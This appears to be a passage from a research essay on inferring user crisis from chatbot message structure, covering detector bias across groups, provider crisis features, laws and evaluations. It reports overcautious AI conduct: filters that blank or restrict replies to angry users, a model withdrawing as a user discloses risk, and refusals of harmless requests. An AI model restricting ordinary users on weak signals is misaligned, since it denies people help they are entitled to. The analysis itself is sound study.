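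Evidence from many days can be much stronger than evidence from one. Suppose a worrying sign appears on 30% of days for people who are getting worse and on 15% of days for everyone else, a likelihood ratio of 2 for a single day. A rule that flagged anyone with at least five such days in two weeks would find 42% of the people getting worse and flag about 5% of the others, a ratio of about 9. But at a base rate of 0.15%, only 1.3% of the flagged users would be getting worse. The calculation also assumes that days are independent, but someone with exams or a newborn baby may sleep badly and see few friends for the whole two weeks. A rule that needs two weeks of evidence would also be too late for a crisis that develops in an afternoon.

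Current reference labels can make this kind of detection look worse than it is. The judge in the Ash audit could read summaries of a user's earlier sessions, but it was instructed not to flag a conversation for cumulative risk unless the current session contained clear signs. This rule sensibly avoids treating people as suicidal because of their past, but if a system correctly noticed three weeks of decline, its flags on conversations without clear signs would count as false alarms.

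To score such a system fairly, researchers would need to know what happened to the person afterward. Morrin and colleagues propose asking users to donate their transcripts and, with their consent, linking these to health records of events such as hospital admissions and self-harm. They point out that people in very different mental states can write in similar language, and that the patients at highest risk sometimes say the least.

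## Whether the markers work equally well for different groups

A detector can work much worse for one group than its average error rate across all users suggests. In one study of depression, models that predicted White Americans' symptoms moderately well from their Facebook posts barely worked for Black Americans. No comparable study seems to exist for acute distress or for the four structural markers, so most claims about other groups are inferences from how people in those groups write.

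### How a detector becomes biased

A group's ordinary style may look like a marker of distress. In the Australian typing study, boys typed more slowly than girls, and this difference was larger than the difference linked to loss of interest. A detector that treated slow typing as a sign of distress and used one threshold for everyone would flag more boys than girls, even if both groups were equally distressed.

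A marker may also track distress in one group but not in another. *Automated Speech Analysis for Screening and Monitoring Bipolar Depression* did not find the link between "I" words and depression seen in English among its Korean speakers. Language may not be the only reason, because all of them already had bipolar disorder. *Depression across cultures and linguistic identities* describes a study in which Romanian patients with depression used "we" forms more than "I" forms.

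Reference labels may be less accurate for some groups even if a marker works equally well for everyone. *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare* (2025) gave hospital summaries to a small language model, OLMo-7B-Instruct, and asked it whether each patient was at risk of depression. When the prompt stated the patient's group, the model rated women at higher risk than men (a gap of 3.6%) and Black patients at higher risk than White patients (4.3%). A detector trained on such ratings would learn the same gap, and testing it against those ratings would not reveal the gap.

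### Depression markers in Black and White Americans

For *Key language markers of depression on social media depend on race*, Rai, Stade and colleagues (2024) recruited 868 American Facebook users, half Black and half White, with similar ages and genders in both groups. About three-quarters were women. Participants completed the PHQ-9 depression questionnaire and shared their status updates. The researchers analyzed the updates with LIWC and a program that groups related words into topics.

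Across the whole sample, more depressed people used more "I" words, as in earlier research, but the link appeared only among White participants. Black participants used "I" more often than White participants, and their rates were unrelated to how depressed they were. A threshold on "I" words would therefore flag Black users more often without indicating how depressed they are.

The researchers also found 23 topics of negative emotion that were linked to depression across the whole sample. For five of them, including self-criticism, worthlessness and despair, the link again held only among White participants. For the other 18, the link did not differ significantly by race.

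They then trained a separate model on each group's posts and tested both models on both groups. The table gives the correlation between the severity the models predicted and the severity participants reported.

| Posts used for training | Tested on White participants | Tested on Black participants |
|---|---|---|
| White participants' | 0.392 | 0.132 |
| Black participants' | 0.204 | 0.126 |

If each group contained equal numbers of depressed and non-depressed people, a correlation of 0.392 would correspond to an AUC of about 0.73, and 0.132 to about 0.57. With 434 people in each group, the gap between the correlations is much too large to be due to chance. Models built on BERT, an early language model, showed the same pattern with lower correlations. Training on Black participants' own posts did not help, so the absence of such posts from the training data cannot be the whole explanation.

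#### Replies to the study

Two published letters question how far the result extends. In one, *Large language models for depression prediction*, Wang (2024) finds it odd that the models trained on Black participants' posts did better on White participants than on Black ones, since models usually work best on text like their training data. Wang argues that this casts doubt on the results, particularly as the original paper omits details such as the size of the training and test sets. But the difference between 0.204 and 0.126 could easily be chance in groups of this size. It could also be real, if the models learned signals that both groups share but that are stronger in White participants' posts.

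Wang's other objection is more persuasive. Rai and colleagues used BERT only to turn posts into numbers and did not retrain it for the task, although retraining usually gives better results. A stronger model might find signals that theirs missed.

De Freitas (2024), in *Do "Black individuals" really display no linguistic markers of depression?*, points out that Facebook posts are public. People often hide mental illness from an audience, and discrimination may give Black Americans more reason to do so. They might express depression more openly in text messages, in therapy or to a chatbot. This is plausible, and it matters because chatbot conversations feel private, but the letter has no data on what Black users write in private. Sharath Guntuku, who co-wrote the study, mentioned similar possibilities to Penn LDI, a health policy institute, including differences in self-disclosure and online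 vocabulary.

The questionnaire is another possible cause. If the PHQ-9 measured depression less accurately in Black participants, the correlations would be lower for them even if their posts were just as informative.

*Depressive Symptoms Are Associated with Linguistic Features of Negative but Not Positive* calls the finding "emerging evidence". Although provisional, it is a good reason not to assume that a marker works for everyone because it works on average. According to *Language, Speech, and Facial Expression Features for Artificial Intelligence–Based Detection*, the meta-analysis by Edwards and Holtzman suggested that the link between "I" and depression was equally strong across ages, genders, and public and private language. Even a marker that is equally reliable across all of those categories can fail for a group that nobody examined separately.

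### Gender and age at a German chat service

Efe and colleagues analyzed the messages of 6,962 krisenchat users who had completed a feedback survey. Counselors had recorded a gender for 5,978 of them, of whom 4,988 (83%) were female, 881 were male and 109 were "diverse", a category that included nonbinary users and those unsure of their gender.

| Share of words | Female | Male | Diverse | Variation explained by gender |
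|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I" words | 11.71% | 10.81% | 11.79% | 2% |
| Negations | 3.76% | 3.62% | 3.94% | 0.2% |
| Negative emotion words | 3.24% | 3.13% | 3.02% | Under 0.5% |

These differences in averages are small, but they can still matter at a high threshold. If the scores follow bell curves, a threshold that flagged the 10% of male users with the most "I" words would flag about 16% of female users. The extra flags might be correct, because counselors also recorded psychiatric symptoms somewhat more often for female users (odds ratio 1.18). To show bias, researchers would have to compare female and male users who were equally distressed.

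The words themselves were weak signs of symptoms. The odds ratio for symptoms was 1.05 for each additional percentage point of "I" words in a user's text, 1.11 for negations and 1.15 for negative emotion words. Counselors recorded symptoms for 69.5% of all users, and the expected figure for someone one standard deviation above average in "I" words would be about 72%. The full model, which also included age and gender, had an R² of 0.124; the researchers considered values above 0.20 acceptable. Negations had the strongest correlation with suicidality, at 0.18.

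Efe and colleagues recommend that counselors look more closely for symptoms when these words are frequent, particularly among female and diverse users. Their analysis doesn't support singling out those groups, because it adjusted for gender in a single model but did not test whether the words were more informative for some genders than others. Because so few users were male, the overall odds ratios mostly describe girls and young women, and the words could mean something different in boys' messages without changing the results much.

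The labels may also differ by gender. Volunteer counselors noted symptoms from what users told them, without a standard questionnaire. If boys disclosed less, counselors would record fewer symptoms for them than for girls who were just as unwell. This is plausible, but the study could not test it.

There is even less evidence on age. Krisenchat's users were 8 to 25 years old, and the study did not test whether the markers worked differently by age. Nobody seems to have tested whether any of the four markers signals a crisis equally well in teenagers and in people over 60. Differences in age and gender can also distort comparisons between groups of writers. In the study by ten Thij and colleagues, about two-thirds of the Twitter users with an identified gender were men, so some of the contrast with the helpline's users may be due to gender.

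### Dialect and second-language English

*AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* found that language models matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs than speakers of standard American English, although the text never mentioned race. In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) collected more than 24,000 responses on sensitive topics from two open models. The models almost never refused to answer prompts written in a dialect such as African American English or Singlish. They gave less helpful responses to users who stated their group instead of writing in its dialect.

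Neither study tested whether models detect distress. But if a model responds less cautiously when someone writes in dialect, it might also be less likely to detect a crisis. No published study seems to have tested a crisis classifier on dialect.

Many fairness tests would not detect such a problem, because they change only the identity that a text states. *HALF* (2025) describes a typical method for suicide-risk detection. A language model removes clues about the writer from each post, and the researchers then insert 18 combinations of gender, ethnicity and age into a template. *Safer for Whom?* (2026) similarly attaches short biographies to real questions from an eating-disorder forum. If the tested model's answer changes, the stated identity must be the cause. But a model could pass such a test and still misread how members of a group write. Haq and Saldías's results show that dialect and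 stated identity can have different effects.

Bias may also be worst where structural markers would be most useful. In *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch*, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 11 language models on emergency calls that differed in the religious appearance, gender or race of the people involved. The models showed bias when an incident's severity was unclear, but the bias largely disappeared when the call's content made the priority clear. If crisis detection works the same way, bias would affect messages with worrying structure but ambiguous content much more than plain statements of intent.

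The closest evidence on people writing in a second language comes from software that guesses whether a machine wrote a text. Chambers and Kelley (2026), in *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated*, cite research in which such detectors flagged non-native English writers more often. Turnitin reported a significant difference for its own detector only in texts under 300 words, a range that includes almost all chat messages. These detectors don't look for distress, so the findings show only that a classifier can mistake second-language style for something else. Similar errors in crisis detection are plausible, but nobody seems to have measured them.

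### Languages other than English

Some general chatbots respond differently to the same problem in different languages. In *Language and cultural prompts influence large language models' responses*, ChatGPT-4o was given a message from a friend who showed signs of depression. On average, it rated its likelihood of recommending a therapist at 81 when the message was in English and 72 when it was in Chinese. Its ratings of how depressed the friend was differed by less than two points, so the language affected the advice more than the assessment. In *LLM-Powered Automatic Translation and Urgency in Crisis Scenarios* (2026), models rated the urgency of the same humanitarian crisis differently in different languages, while people's ratings stayed consistent.

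Raihan, Puspo and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Mental Health*, tested seven models, all now outdated, on eight sets of posts about depression or suicidal ideation in six languages. On the four suicidal-ideation sets, GPT-4o's best F1 score, which combines sensitivity and precision, ranged from 0.84 in Spanish to 0.94 in Portuguese. The sets differ in size and labeling as well as language, so the gap does not show that the model is less accurate for Spanish speakers.

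The researchers also translated each set into English and back, and report lower scores on the translated text. They write that the drop varied by language, but in their tables for step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4o's score fell by exactly 0.07 on all eight sets and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's by exactly 0.06. Real measurements on eight different datasets would be very unlikely to produce such uniform drops, so these figures need checking before anyone relies on them.

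A few markers may carry over between languages. *This and that in depression* used a task in which people choose between words such as "this" and "that", and one model covering seven languages could identify depression from their choices. But people made these choices in a structured test and may use the words differently in a chat.

Combined scores can hide weak performance in a single language. Anthropic tested Claude Fable 5.1 on harmful requests in seven languages and reports that 99.5% of the model's responses on the company's website were harmless. If every language had the same number of requests, the combined score could come from 99.5% in each, or from 100% in six and less than 97% in the seventh.

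### Autistic and other neurodivergent writers

Chambers and Kelley ran almost 60,000 Reddit posts through a detector for machine-written text. It flagged 1.9% of posts from autism forums and 1.5% of posts from general forums. When they cut longer posts to exactly 300 words, the figures were 1.7% and 1.2%, and the odds of a flag were 50% higher for the autism forums after adjusting for several features of style. They grouped writers only by forum, so some were probably in the wrong group. The researchers suspect this made the measured gap smaller than the real one.

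The researchers could not explain the difference. The posts from autism forums were about as predictable as the others, and their sentence lengths varied about as much. The result shows that a classifier can treat autistic writers differently for reasons its users cannot see, but it does not show that a crisis detector would.

Plank and Zlomuzica found that posts on forums for autism and attention deficit hyperactivity disorder were less coherent, which is still the measured difference most relevant to the four markers. It is less clear whether these writers use more absolutist words. Diagnostic guides describe autistic language as "rigid" and "repetitive", but most of the research behind such descriptions concerns children's speech. No published study seems to have tested a distress detector on neurodivergent writers.

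### Why error rates cannot all be equal

A detector with a specificity of 99% in one group and 97% in another would raise about 10,000 false alarms per million users in the first group and 30,000 in the second. If 0.15% of each group were in crisis and the detector found 90% of those users, about 12% of its flags would be correct in the first group and 4% in the second.

The developer might never notice the difference. If the second group made up a tenth of all users, overall specificity would still look fine at 98.8%, but that tenth would receive a quarter of the false alarms. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, a test would need about 770 users not in crisis from each group. Sensitivity is harder to compare because distinguishing 90% from 80% takes about 200 people in crisis per group. At a base rate of 0.15%, finding that many would require more than 130,000 randomly chosen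 users per group.

A detector can have the same sensitivity and false-alarm rate in two groups and still produce flags that are correct more often in one of them. A flag multiplies the odds of distress by the same likelihood ratio in both groups, so it is more likely to be correct in the group where distress is more common. The only exception is a detector with no false alarms, whose flags are always correct.

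Base rates of distress differ between groups. *Language use on Twitter reflects social structure and social disparities* cites a survey from the COVID-19 pandemic in which 22% of Latinos and 14% of White people in the United States had high psychological distress. The table applies a hypothetical detector to those rates.

| Group and detector | Base rate | Sensitivity | False-alarm rate | Positive predictive value |
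|---|---|---|---|---|
| White users | 14% | 70% | 10% | 53% |
| Latino users, same error rates | 22% | 70% | 10% | 66% |
| Latino users, with more false alarms | 22% | 70% | 17% | 53% |
| Latino users, with more missed cases | 22% | 40% | 10% | 53% |

To give flags the same predictive value in both groups, a developer must accept either a higher false-alarm rate among Latino users or lower sensitivity, which means missing a larger share of the Latino users who are in distress. Keeping false-alarm rates equal would require the lower sensitivity, which would be hard to justify here.

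Which measure should be equal across groups depends on what a flag does. If a false alarm could send police to someone's home, equal false-alarm rates matter most, because they give people who are not in crisis the same protection in every group. If a flag only leads to an offer of help, equal sensitivity matters more.

### Remedies and what they cost

With a personal baseline, a system would no longer flag a boy just because he always types slowly, and it would not need to know his gender. But it would be more intrusive because it would have to store a record of how he writes. It would also have no baseline for someone who first opens the chatbot during a crisis, and it would treat months of distress as normal if the record began after the distress did. A baseline also would not help if a marker does not change with distress in that person's group. Rai and colleagues compared different people,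 so their results don't show whether "I" words rise when a Black user becomes more depressed than usual.

Separate thresholds need less history but require the system to know each user's group. In the krisenchat data, flagging 10% of each gender would require a threshold of about 14.1% "I" words for male users and 14.8% for female users. Counselors recorded gender, but it was still missing for 14% of users. A chatbot would have to ask or guess, and guessing creates a privacy problem. Chambers and Kelley describe researchers who trained a model to identify autistic Twitter users, then deleted the model and its data over concerns about harm and consent.

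Setting a separate threshold for each group also cannot make a weak marker informative. If each threshold wrongly flagged 10% of users who were not depressed, the AUCs implied by the Facebook study would mean detecting about 33% of depressed White users but only about 15% of depressed Black users. Detecting 33% of depressed Black users would mean wrongly flagging about 24% of Black users who were not depressed.

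Of the ten depression-screening models in *Use and Performance of Language-based Artificial Intelligence (AI) Models*, seven used English, and only four had been tested on data from a different source. Training on more dialects and languages should reduce mistakes about ordinary style, but in the Facebook study, training on Black participants' posts did not improve predictions for Black participants. A few hundred people may be too few to learn from, or the posts may contain little information about depression. Finding out would require private messages from many more people, and interviews that measured their distress independently of their writing. The people asked to share this material would be the ones whom current systems serve worst, with no assurance of a better detector.

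## What happens when a chatbot acts on these signals

Gating means changing what a chatbot does when a signal of crisis crosses a threshold, and it ranges from showing a helpline number to calling the police. Mild responses can make sense even when most flags are wrong, but severe ones require far more certainty than any detector can provide when so few of a general chatbot's users are in crisis. Structural markers alone are probably too weak to justify even the mildest response.

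### How certain a system needs to be

Let p be the probability that a flagged person is in crisis, B the benefit of responding if they are, and H the harm of responding if they are not. On average, a response does more good than harm if

p × B > (1 − p) × H

which rearranges to

p > H / (H + B)

The table lists responses roughly from least to most intrusive. The values of H and B are invented, and only their ratio affects the threshold.

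| Response | What a false alarm costs the user | H | B | Act above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Showing a helpline banner | A moment's distraction | 1 | 50 | 2% |
| Asking directly about suicide | An awkward question | 2 | 50 | 4% |
| Changing tone | Stilted or patronizing replies | 2 | 20 | 9% |
| Switching to a more cautious model | Worse help with the original task | 5 | 20 | 20% |
| Refusing to help or ending the chat | No help at all | 20 | 5 | 80% |
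| Alerting staff or a relative | Loss of privacy, strained relationships | 50 | 50 | 50% |
| Calling emergency services | A frightening visit, possibly detention | 200 | 50 | 80% |

A good filter on a general chatbot, with about 16% of its flags correct, would meet the first three thresholds but none of the others. One absolutist word raises the chance of acute distress from 1 in 1,000 to about 2 in 1,000, which is too low to justify even a banner. All four structural markers together raise it to about 1.3%, which is still too low. A banner would be justified only if its benefit were at least 76 times its harm for the four markers, and more than 500 times its harm for the single word.

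Ending the chat is much less intrusive than calling the police, but it needs as much certainty because it does so little for someone who is in crisis. If it leaves that person worse off, no level of certainty would justify it. Refusing one dangerous request, such as a question about self-harm methods, needs less certainty about the user's state because it withholds very little from other users and the reason for refusing is in the request itself.

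The rule compares each response with doing nothing, so it doesn't show which response is best. At a probability of 85%, both a banner and a police visit pass. But with these values the banner's expected net benefit is about 42 and the visit's is 12.5, because the visit does much more harm when the flag is wrong. H should also include harm to people the system never flagged, because someone who hears about a mistaken police visit may decide not to tell a chatbot anything.

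### What providers do now

Chatbot products respond to risk "in different, often opaque, ways", according to Partnership on AI (2026), a nonprofit that develops guidance for the industry. Published policies at least show how far each company is prepared to escalate.

OpenAI's ChatGPT points users to crisis lines, suggests breaks in long sessions and refuses to give instructions for self-harm. In October 2025, the company reported that it was also moving sensitive conversations to safer models.

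Since May 2026, adults have been able to name someone for ChatGPT to alert. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes the steps. The user nominates an adult, who has a week to accept. If automated monitoring later detects talk of self-harm that suggests a serious safety concern, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify this person and offers ways to start a conversation with them. Trained staff then review the case. If they agree that it is serious, ChatGPT sends the contact a short message that does not quote the chat. Parents who have linked their account to a teenager's can receive similar alerts.

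OpenAI aims to finish these reviews in under an hour. That is fast for a human check, but in the study that questioned people every ten minutes, elevated suicidal thinking lasted only one to three hours on average. The feature also requires users to set up a contact beforehand, so a person who first opens ChatGPT during a crisis won't have one. Someone already in crisis may find the feature hard to set up, according to NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026).

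Whether OpenAI contacts the police depends on who is in danger. In August 2025, the company said it was not referring self-harm cases to law enforcement, citing how private ChatGPT conversations are. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) says the company notifies law enforcement of an imminent and credible risk to others. For self-harm, the document lists crisis resources, encouragement to seek professional or emergency help, and alerts to parents.

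Anthropic's published response to users at risk is near the bottom of the ladder. A separate classifier, not the main model, scans conversations on Claude.ai and triggers a banner with local helplines. Anthropic's *Crisis Helpline Support in Claude* explains that users can dismiss the banner for about two hours and that ignoring it does not affect their account. The banner may also offer a safety plan from the nonprofit Koko, which is a short personal guide to getting through suicidal moments. The company would "rather offer support when it's not needed" than miss someone, so it in effect chooses a low threshold for a response with a small H.

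Anthropic shows the banner to people who may be in crisis, but also to people seeking advice about someone else and in conversations about fiction with strong themes of suicide or self-harm. Showing it to a novelist writing such fiction is therefore not a false alarm by the company's standard. That is reasonable for a banner, but it would be a serious problem if the same flag restricted the conversation.

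Pi, a chatbot made by Inflection AI, directs users to local crisis services. The company's *Crisis Prevention and Safety Protocol* adds that Pi will interrupt conversations that could encourage suicidal thoughts or self-harm.

None of the three companies says in these documents that it uses typing speed, fragmentation, absolutist words or narrowed alternatives. OpenAI comes closest when it refers to "subtle or evolving cues", but it explains these in terms of requests whose meaning changes in light of earlier messages. The descriptions are too general to rule out the use of structural markers. A classifier trained on whole conversations may also have learned to respond to style without its developers intending it.

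### What the law requires

*California SB-243 (Companion chatbots)* bars operators from letting companion chatbots, which are built for ongoing social interaction, engage with users unless the operator maintains a protocol for preventing content about suicidal ideation, suicide or self-harm. The protocol must include referring users who express any of these to a crisis service, and the operator must publish its details online.

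California's law also requires operators to remind minors at least every three hours that they are talking to a machine and should take a break, according to Skadden's *New California ‘Companion Chatbot’ Law Imposes Disclosure, Safety Protocol and Annual Reporting* (2025). From July 1, 2027, operators must also report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention under the California Legislature's *CA SB243*. Individuals can sue for damages of at least $1,000, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*.

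New York's law on AI companions, which took effect in November 2025, requires operators to make reasonable efforts to detect expressions of suicidal ideation or self-harm and to refer the user to a crisis service.

Both laws depend on what a user expresses, so a company could comply by responding to explicit content alone, without inferring a crisis from how someone types. The referral they require is one of the mildest responses, and a company that ended chats or called the police would be going beyond it. The threat of lawsuits could still push companies to lower their thresholds for responding, since a missed crisis is much easier to sue over than an unnecessary referral banner.

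### From recognizing a crisis to helping

Detecting a crisis is only useful if the chatbot then replies well. *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout et al., 2026) tested 25 models on 718 simulated conversations in which clinicians and crisis counselors wrote the users' messages. For each conversation, a language model drafted criteria for a good reply, such as acknowledging the danger or naming a suitable service, and the clinicians then heavily rewrote them. Three of the 25 models also judged whether each reply met the criteria. Their majority verdicts agreed with the clinicians' labels slightly better than the clinicians agreed with one another, and a panel of entirely different judges produced almost the same ranking of the models.

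The best model met 88.4% of the criteria, weighted by importance, and the median model met 71.4%. In 35.3% of the conversations where a model met every criterion for recognizing the crisis, it missed at least one action that clinicians wanted, such as referring the user to a particular service. For the best model, the figure was 15.9%.

Even in conversations with a missing action, the model usually encouraged the user to contact some person or service. It did so in 94.5% of the 200 such conversations that Rein and colleagues examined. In the other 5.5%, it suggested no source of human help, which works out to about 2% of all the conversations that models fully recognized. Some of the failures also reflect the scoring, which counted only the final reply. In 21% of the multi-turn conversations in the sample, the model had suggested a source of human help earlier and did not repeat it.

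The median model met 94.5% of the criteria for avoiding harmful content but only 46% of those for calming the situation. Scores varied little with the stage of the crisis, from 70.0% for users planning to harm themselves to 71.9% for those already acting.

A high score does not necessarily mean good care. Longer replies scored higher, and the top-scoring model wrote a median of 747 words, more than twice the typical length. When the researchers adjusted for length, it fell from first place to seventh. Someone in acute distress may not read a reply that long. A reply's score was only weakly related to whether clinicians said they would send it, and the clinicians hardly agreed with one another on that question. OpenAI found more agreement among its own experts, who gave the same verdict on whether a reply was desirable 71% to 77% of the time.

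When the models were asked to compare their own replies with ones that added a missing referral or other resource, 39.4% of their explanations included an explicit argument that leaving it out was right. Omitting it may sometimes have been right, because repeating a helpline number to someone who has just explained why they won't call it can sound like a refusal to listen. Rein and colleagues don't settle whether the omissions were justified.

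An earlier evaluation suggests that chatbots may become less willing to talk as a user discloses more. In *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk*, Judd, Vaz and colleagues (2025) recruited 43 American therapists and trainees to play fictional clients in conversations with OLMo-2-32b, an open model. Each client disclosed seven risk factors, including hopelessness and a past suicide attempt, one at a time in one of five random orders. The participants rated 829 replies for recognition of the risk, empathy, encouragement to seek support, specific referrals and an invitation to keep talking.

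As the disclosures accumulated, the model became less likely to invite the client to continue. Judd and colleagues interpret this as withdrawal from people at risk, which could feel like rejection. But every message added a risk factor, so the design cannot separate the effect of risk from that of conversation length. Comparing these conversations with equally long ones about a topic like moving house would have shown whether the model does this in any long conversation. The study also covered only one model, which is now old.

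#### Reported deaths and lawsuits

Some people have told a chatbot about suicidal thoughts that they told nobody else. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) reports on Sophie Rottenberg, who died by suicide in February 2025, aged 29. She had confided in ChatGPT for months but hadn't told her parents, her best friend or her therapist how serious things were. ChatGPT recommended the 988 crisis line, and it is unclear whether she contacted it. Her mother believes that the chatbot kept her from opening up to other people, but we can't tell from the chat log whether she would otherwise have done so.

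Her parents chose not to sue, but other families have. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) reports that the parents of a 16-year-old Californian sued OpenAI in August 2025. The families' lawsuits allege that chatbots led people to suicide or supported them in it.

Rottenberg's disclosures were explicit, so her case raises the question of how a chatbot should respond after detecting distress. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention center at Johns Hopkins, told NPR that someone who intends to die needs to be connected to a person trained to assess the risk and get them into care. With a banner, users have to make that connection themselves.

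### Whether referral helps

The best evidence on referring flagged users comes from *Randomized Controlled Trial of an Online Machine Learning-Driven Risk Assessment and Intervention*, a 2019 study by Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock. The trial took place on Koko, then an anonymous app where people posted about stressful situations and other users replied. Morris had co-founded the company. A classifier flagged posts that suggested a risk of serious, imminent physical harm, and human moderators decided uncertain cases. This process flagged 1,580 of the 29,304 users who posted.

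All participants saw a list of crisis services. The control group then went back to using the app, while the treatment group had to say how likely they were to try one of the services. Only 21.8% of participants in crisis said "very likely". The others in the treatment group chose from a menu of common reasons for not wanting to use a service and read a short answer to each. For example, those who feared that a call would bring the police learned that this happens in fewer than 1% of cases.

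Hours later, the app asked users whether they had used any of the services. Among the 652 who answered, reported use was 23% higher in the treatment group. This is good evidence that a short, automated conversation can make a referral more effective, and it supports the idea that acting on a flag can help.

The trial does not show that a banner works, because both groups saw the list of services. It measured what people said they had done, not whether the services kept them safe. Almost 59% of participants did not reply to the follow-up, and they were slightly more likely to be at high risk than those who did (50.6% compared with 45.8%), though that difference could be due to chance.

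About a third of the flagged users said they were not in crisis. Roughly half of them said the system was wrong, and the rest said they had been writing about someone else. Jaroszewski and colleagues had expected only 9.5% of flags to be false, and they suspect that some users were hiding a crisis. Their suspicion is supported by the follow-up, where 40.7% of respondents who had reported a false alarm said they had used a crisis service.

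But many of the users who denied being in crisis may have been telling the truth. The 9.5% figure came from a test set in which about 22% of posts showed a crisis, judging by the published error rates. If a system with the same sensitivity (64%) and specificity (98%) flagged 5.4% of users, about 65% of its flags would be correct. That is almost exactly the share of flagged users who accepted that they were in crisis. This calculation is rough because it treats each user as one post and ignores the moderators' corrections.

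Most people do not follow a referral on their own. Van der Burgt, a researcher at the Dutch suicide prevention helpline, reports that about 3,800 people a month complete an anonymous test for suicidal thoughts on its website. Around 70% of them score high, but fewer than 10% continue to the page about contacting the helpline. These people had already sought out a suicide prevention site, so users of a general chatbot may well be less willing to follow a referral.

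People who contact crisis services usually feel better afterward. Spahn, Spangenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Low-threshold secondary and tertiary suicide prevention measures*, reviewed 24 studies and found that phone and text crisis services consistently reduced distress and suicidal thoughts in the short term. In one American study, 79% of clients who received follow-up calls said the calls had stopped them from killing themselves. The exception among the crisis services was a moderated Dutch forum where suicidal people talked to one another. Of the users surveyed, 35% felt better afterward, 53% no different and 12% worse. Outreach messages and educational websites had more mixed results.

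Many of these studies compared callers before and after a call, without a control group. Suicidal thinking often eases within hours anyway, so the calls may not have caused all of the improvement.

Low uptake raises the threshold for showing a banner. Suppose the benefit of 50 in the earlier table applies only to people who use the helpline, and about one in five does, roughly the share of Koko users who said they were very likely to. The benefit, B, then falls to about 11, and the threshold rises from 2% to about 8%. A good filter would still clear it, but the four structural markers together would miss it by a wider margin than before.

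### What gating costs users

Researchers have measured the harms much less than the benefits of restricting a chatbot's replies when a user seems distressed. The most obvious harm is losing help with an ordinary problem, as when someone who types angrily about a landlord gets breathing exercises instead of a complaint letter. Companies report low rates of outright refusal. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.5, a model from 2025, refused 0.075% of clearly harmless requests about topics such as suicide prevention research. But that test does not count replies that become vaguer or more cautious, and nobody seems to have published how often ordinary users notice such a change.

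A mistake can also affect later conversations. In tests by OpenAI, the notes that ChatGPT carries over from earlier conversations scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety but only 4.34 for factual accuracy. An inaccurate note could make ChatGPT unnecessarily cautious until the note expires.

Users may also become less open if they know they are being monitored, as critics of monitoring fear. Judd and colleagues point out that people who turn to chatbots for mental health support often say they value the sense of privacy and the freedom from stigma. No published study seems to have tracked whether chatbot users become less open after a system flags them, so this harm is plausible but unmeasured. One hint comes from a Canadian suicide prevention website, described in the review by Spahn and colleagues, where a request for personal information led many users to give up before they reached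 help.

The loss of privacy is more certain. Under Trusted Contact, staff may review a conversation, and a friend or relative learns that self-harm came up. Users agree to this in advance and can remove the contact at any time, which makes it much easier to defend than an alert sent without consent. OpenAI's reviews of possible violence don't depend on such consent. When the company disclosed these reviews in 2025, Futurism collected angry reactions, including one from a public defender who worried about lawyers because they often write about crimes. The reactions show that some users object, but they don't establish that the reviews have harmed anyone.

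People in crisis seem to fear police contact more concretely than any other harm. Jaroszewski and colleagues cite a survey in which 40% of suicidal callers to crisis lines gave fear of hospitalization as a barrier to getting help, and Koko's users commonly believed that calling a helpline would always bring the police. OpenAI doesn't refer self-harm cases to the police, which avoids adding to that fear but leaves some emergencies without a rescue. Police contact is still possible when a chatbot refers someone to a crisis line. OpenAI tells users that these lines may break confidentiality when someone is in immediate, clear danger, though they will try to work with the person first.

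### Restricting the agitated and missing the calm

A system that restricts users based on text structure would restrict people who write in an agitated way, most of whom are not in crisis, and miss people who plan a suicide calmly. Suppose 100 of 100,000 users are in crisis, and 40 of them and 5% of everyone else write in an agitated way. The system would restrict 40 people in crisis along with 4,995 others, and miss the remaining 60 in crisis. Those 60 could include some of the most urgent cases, because phrases about pain and irritability were less typical of imminent risk in the Israeli helpline chats.

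A filter in front of Claude Fable 5 may have reacted to agitation rather than danger, as Rein and colleagues concluded from the model's blank replies. The final reply was blank in 7.5% of runs overall, but in 34.2% of runs in a category called "escalation pattern" and 15.3% of those about uncontrolled anger. In the categories for suicidal ideation and suicide planning, it was blank in 0.8%. The researchers could not tell whether the filter belonged to Anthropic or to the service they used to reach the model, and users of the Claude app may not encounter it. With the next version, Fable 5.1, blank replies fell to 1.7% of runs.

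The finding is a reason for caution, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. The escalation category contained 38 conversations, each run three times with nearly identical results, so the 34.2% amounts to about 13 conversations. Clinicians assigned the categories by type of crisis, so the filter may have been reacting to angry or threatening content rather than an agitated style.

Another result in the paper complicates the claim that the filter did not respond to plans. When the researchers grouped the same conversations by stage, 17.8% of runs at the planning stage were blank, compared with 2.4% at the ideation stage. A conversation can be at the planning stage without belonging to the suicide-planning category, so the filter may have responded to plans in angry conversations, which could include plans to hurt someone else.

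Restricting a chatbot's replies when a user seems agitated could also make the user more agitated. If the chatbot becomes curt or stops replying when someone types angrily, many people will type more angrily, and the system will treat their frustration as further evidence of a crisis. If the restrictions depend on tempo, a user who discovers this can avoid them by slowing down, whereas avoiding a filter based on explicit content would mean leaving out what they wanted to say. A structural filter would mostly keep restricting people who always write in the style that triggers it.

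### Whether asking costs little

Supporters of the form view can reply that none of this applies if the chatbot responds to a marker only by asking a kind question. They can argue that the worst outcome is then a moment of awkwardness, and that the user's answer is far more informative than the marker.

Research in clinical settings has found that asking about suicide does not put the idea into someone's head and may even reduce suicidal thoughts, as Judd and colleagues summarize. That removes the most common and most serious objection to asking. But in those settings a clinician asks, usually once, with time to listen to the answer. The research doesn't show what happens when software puts the question to large numbers of people who were talking about something else.

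An invented example shows how informative it can be to ask users directly about suicide. Suppose 1,000 users write something ambiguous, such as "I can't do this anymore", and 50 of them are in crisis. The chatbot asks all 1,000 whether they are thinking of suicide. If 60% of those in crisis and 2% of the others say yes, that makes 49 people, 30 of whom are in crisis.

| | Users | In crisis | Chance of crisis |
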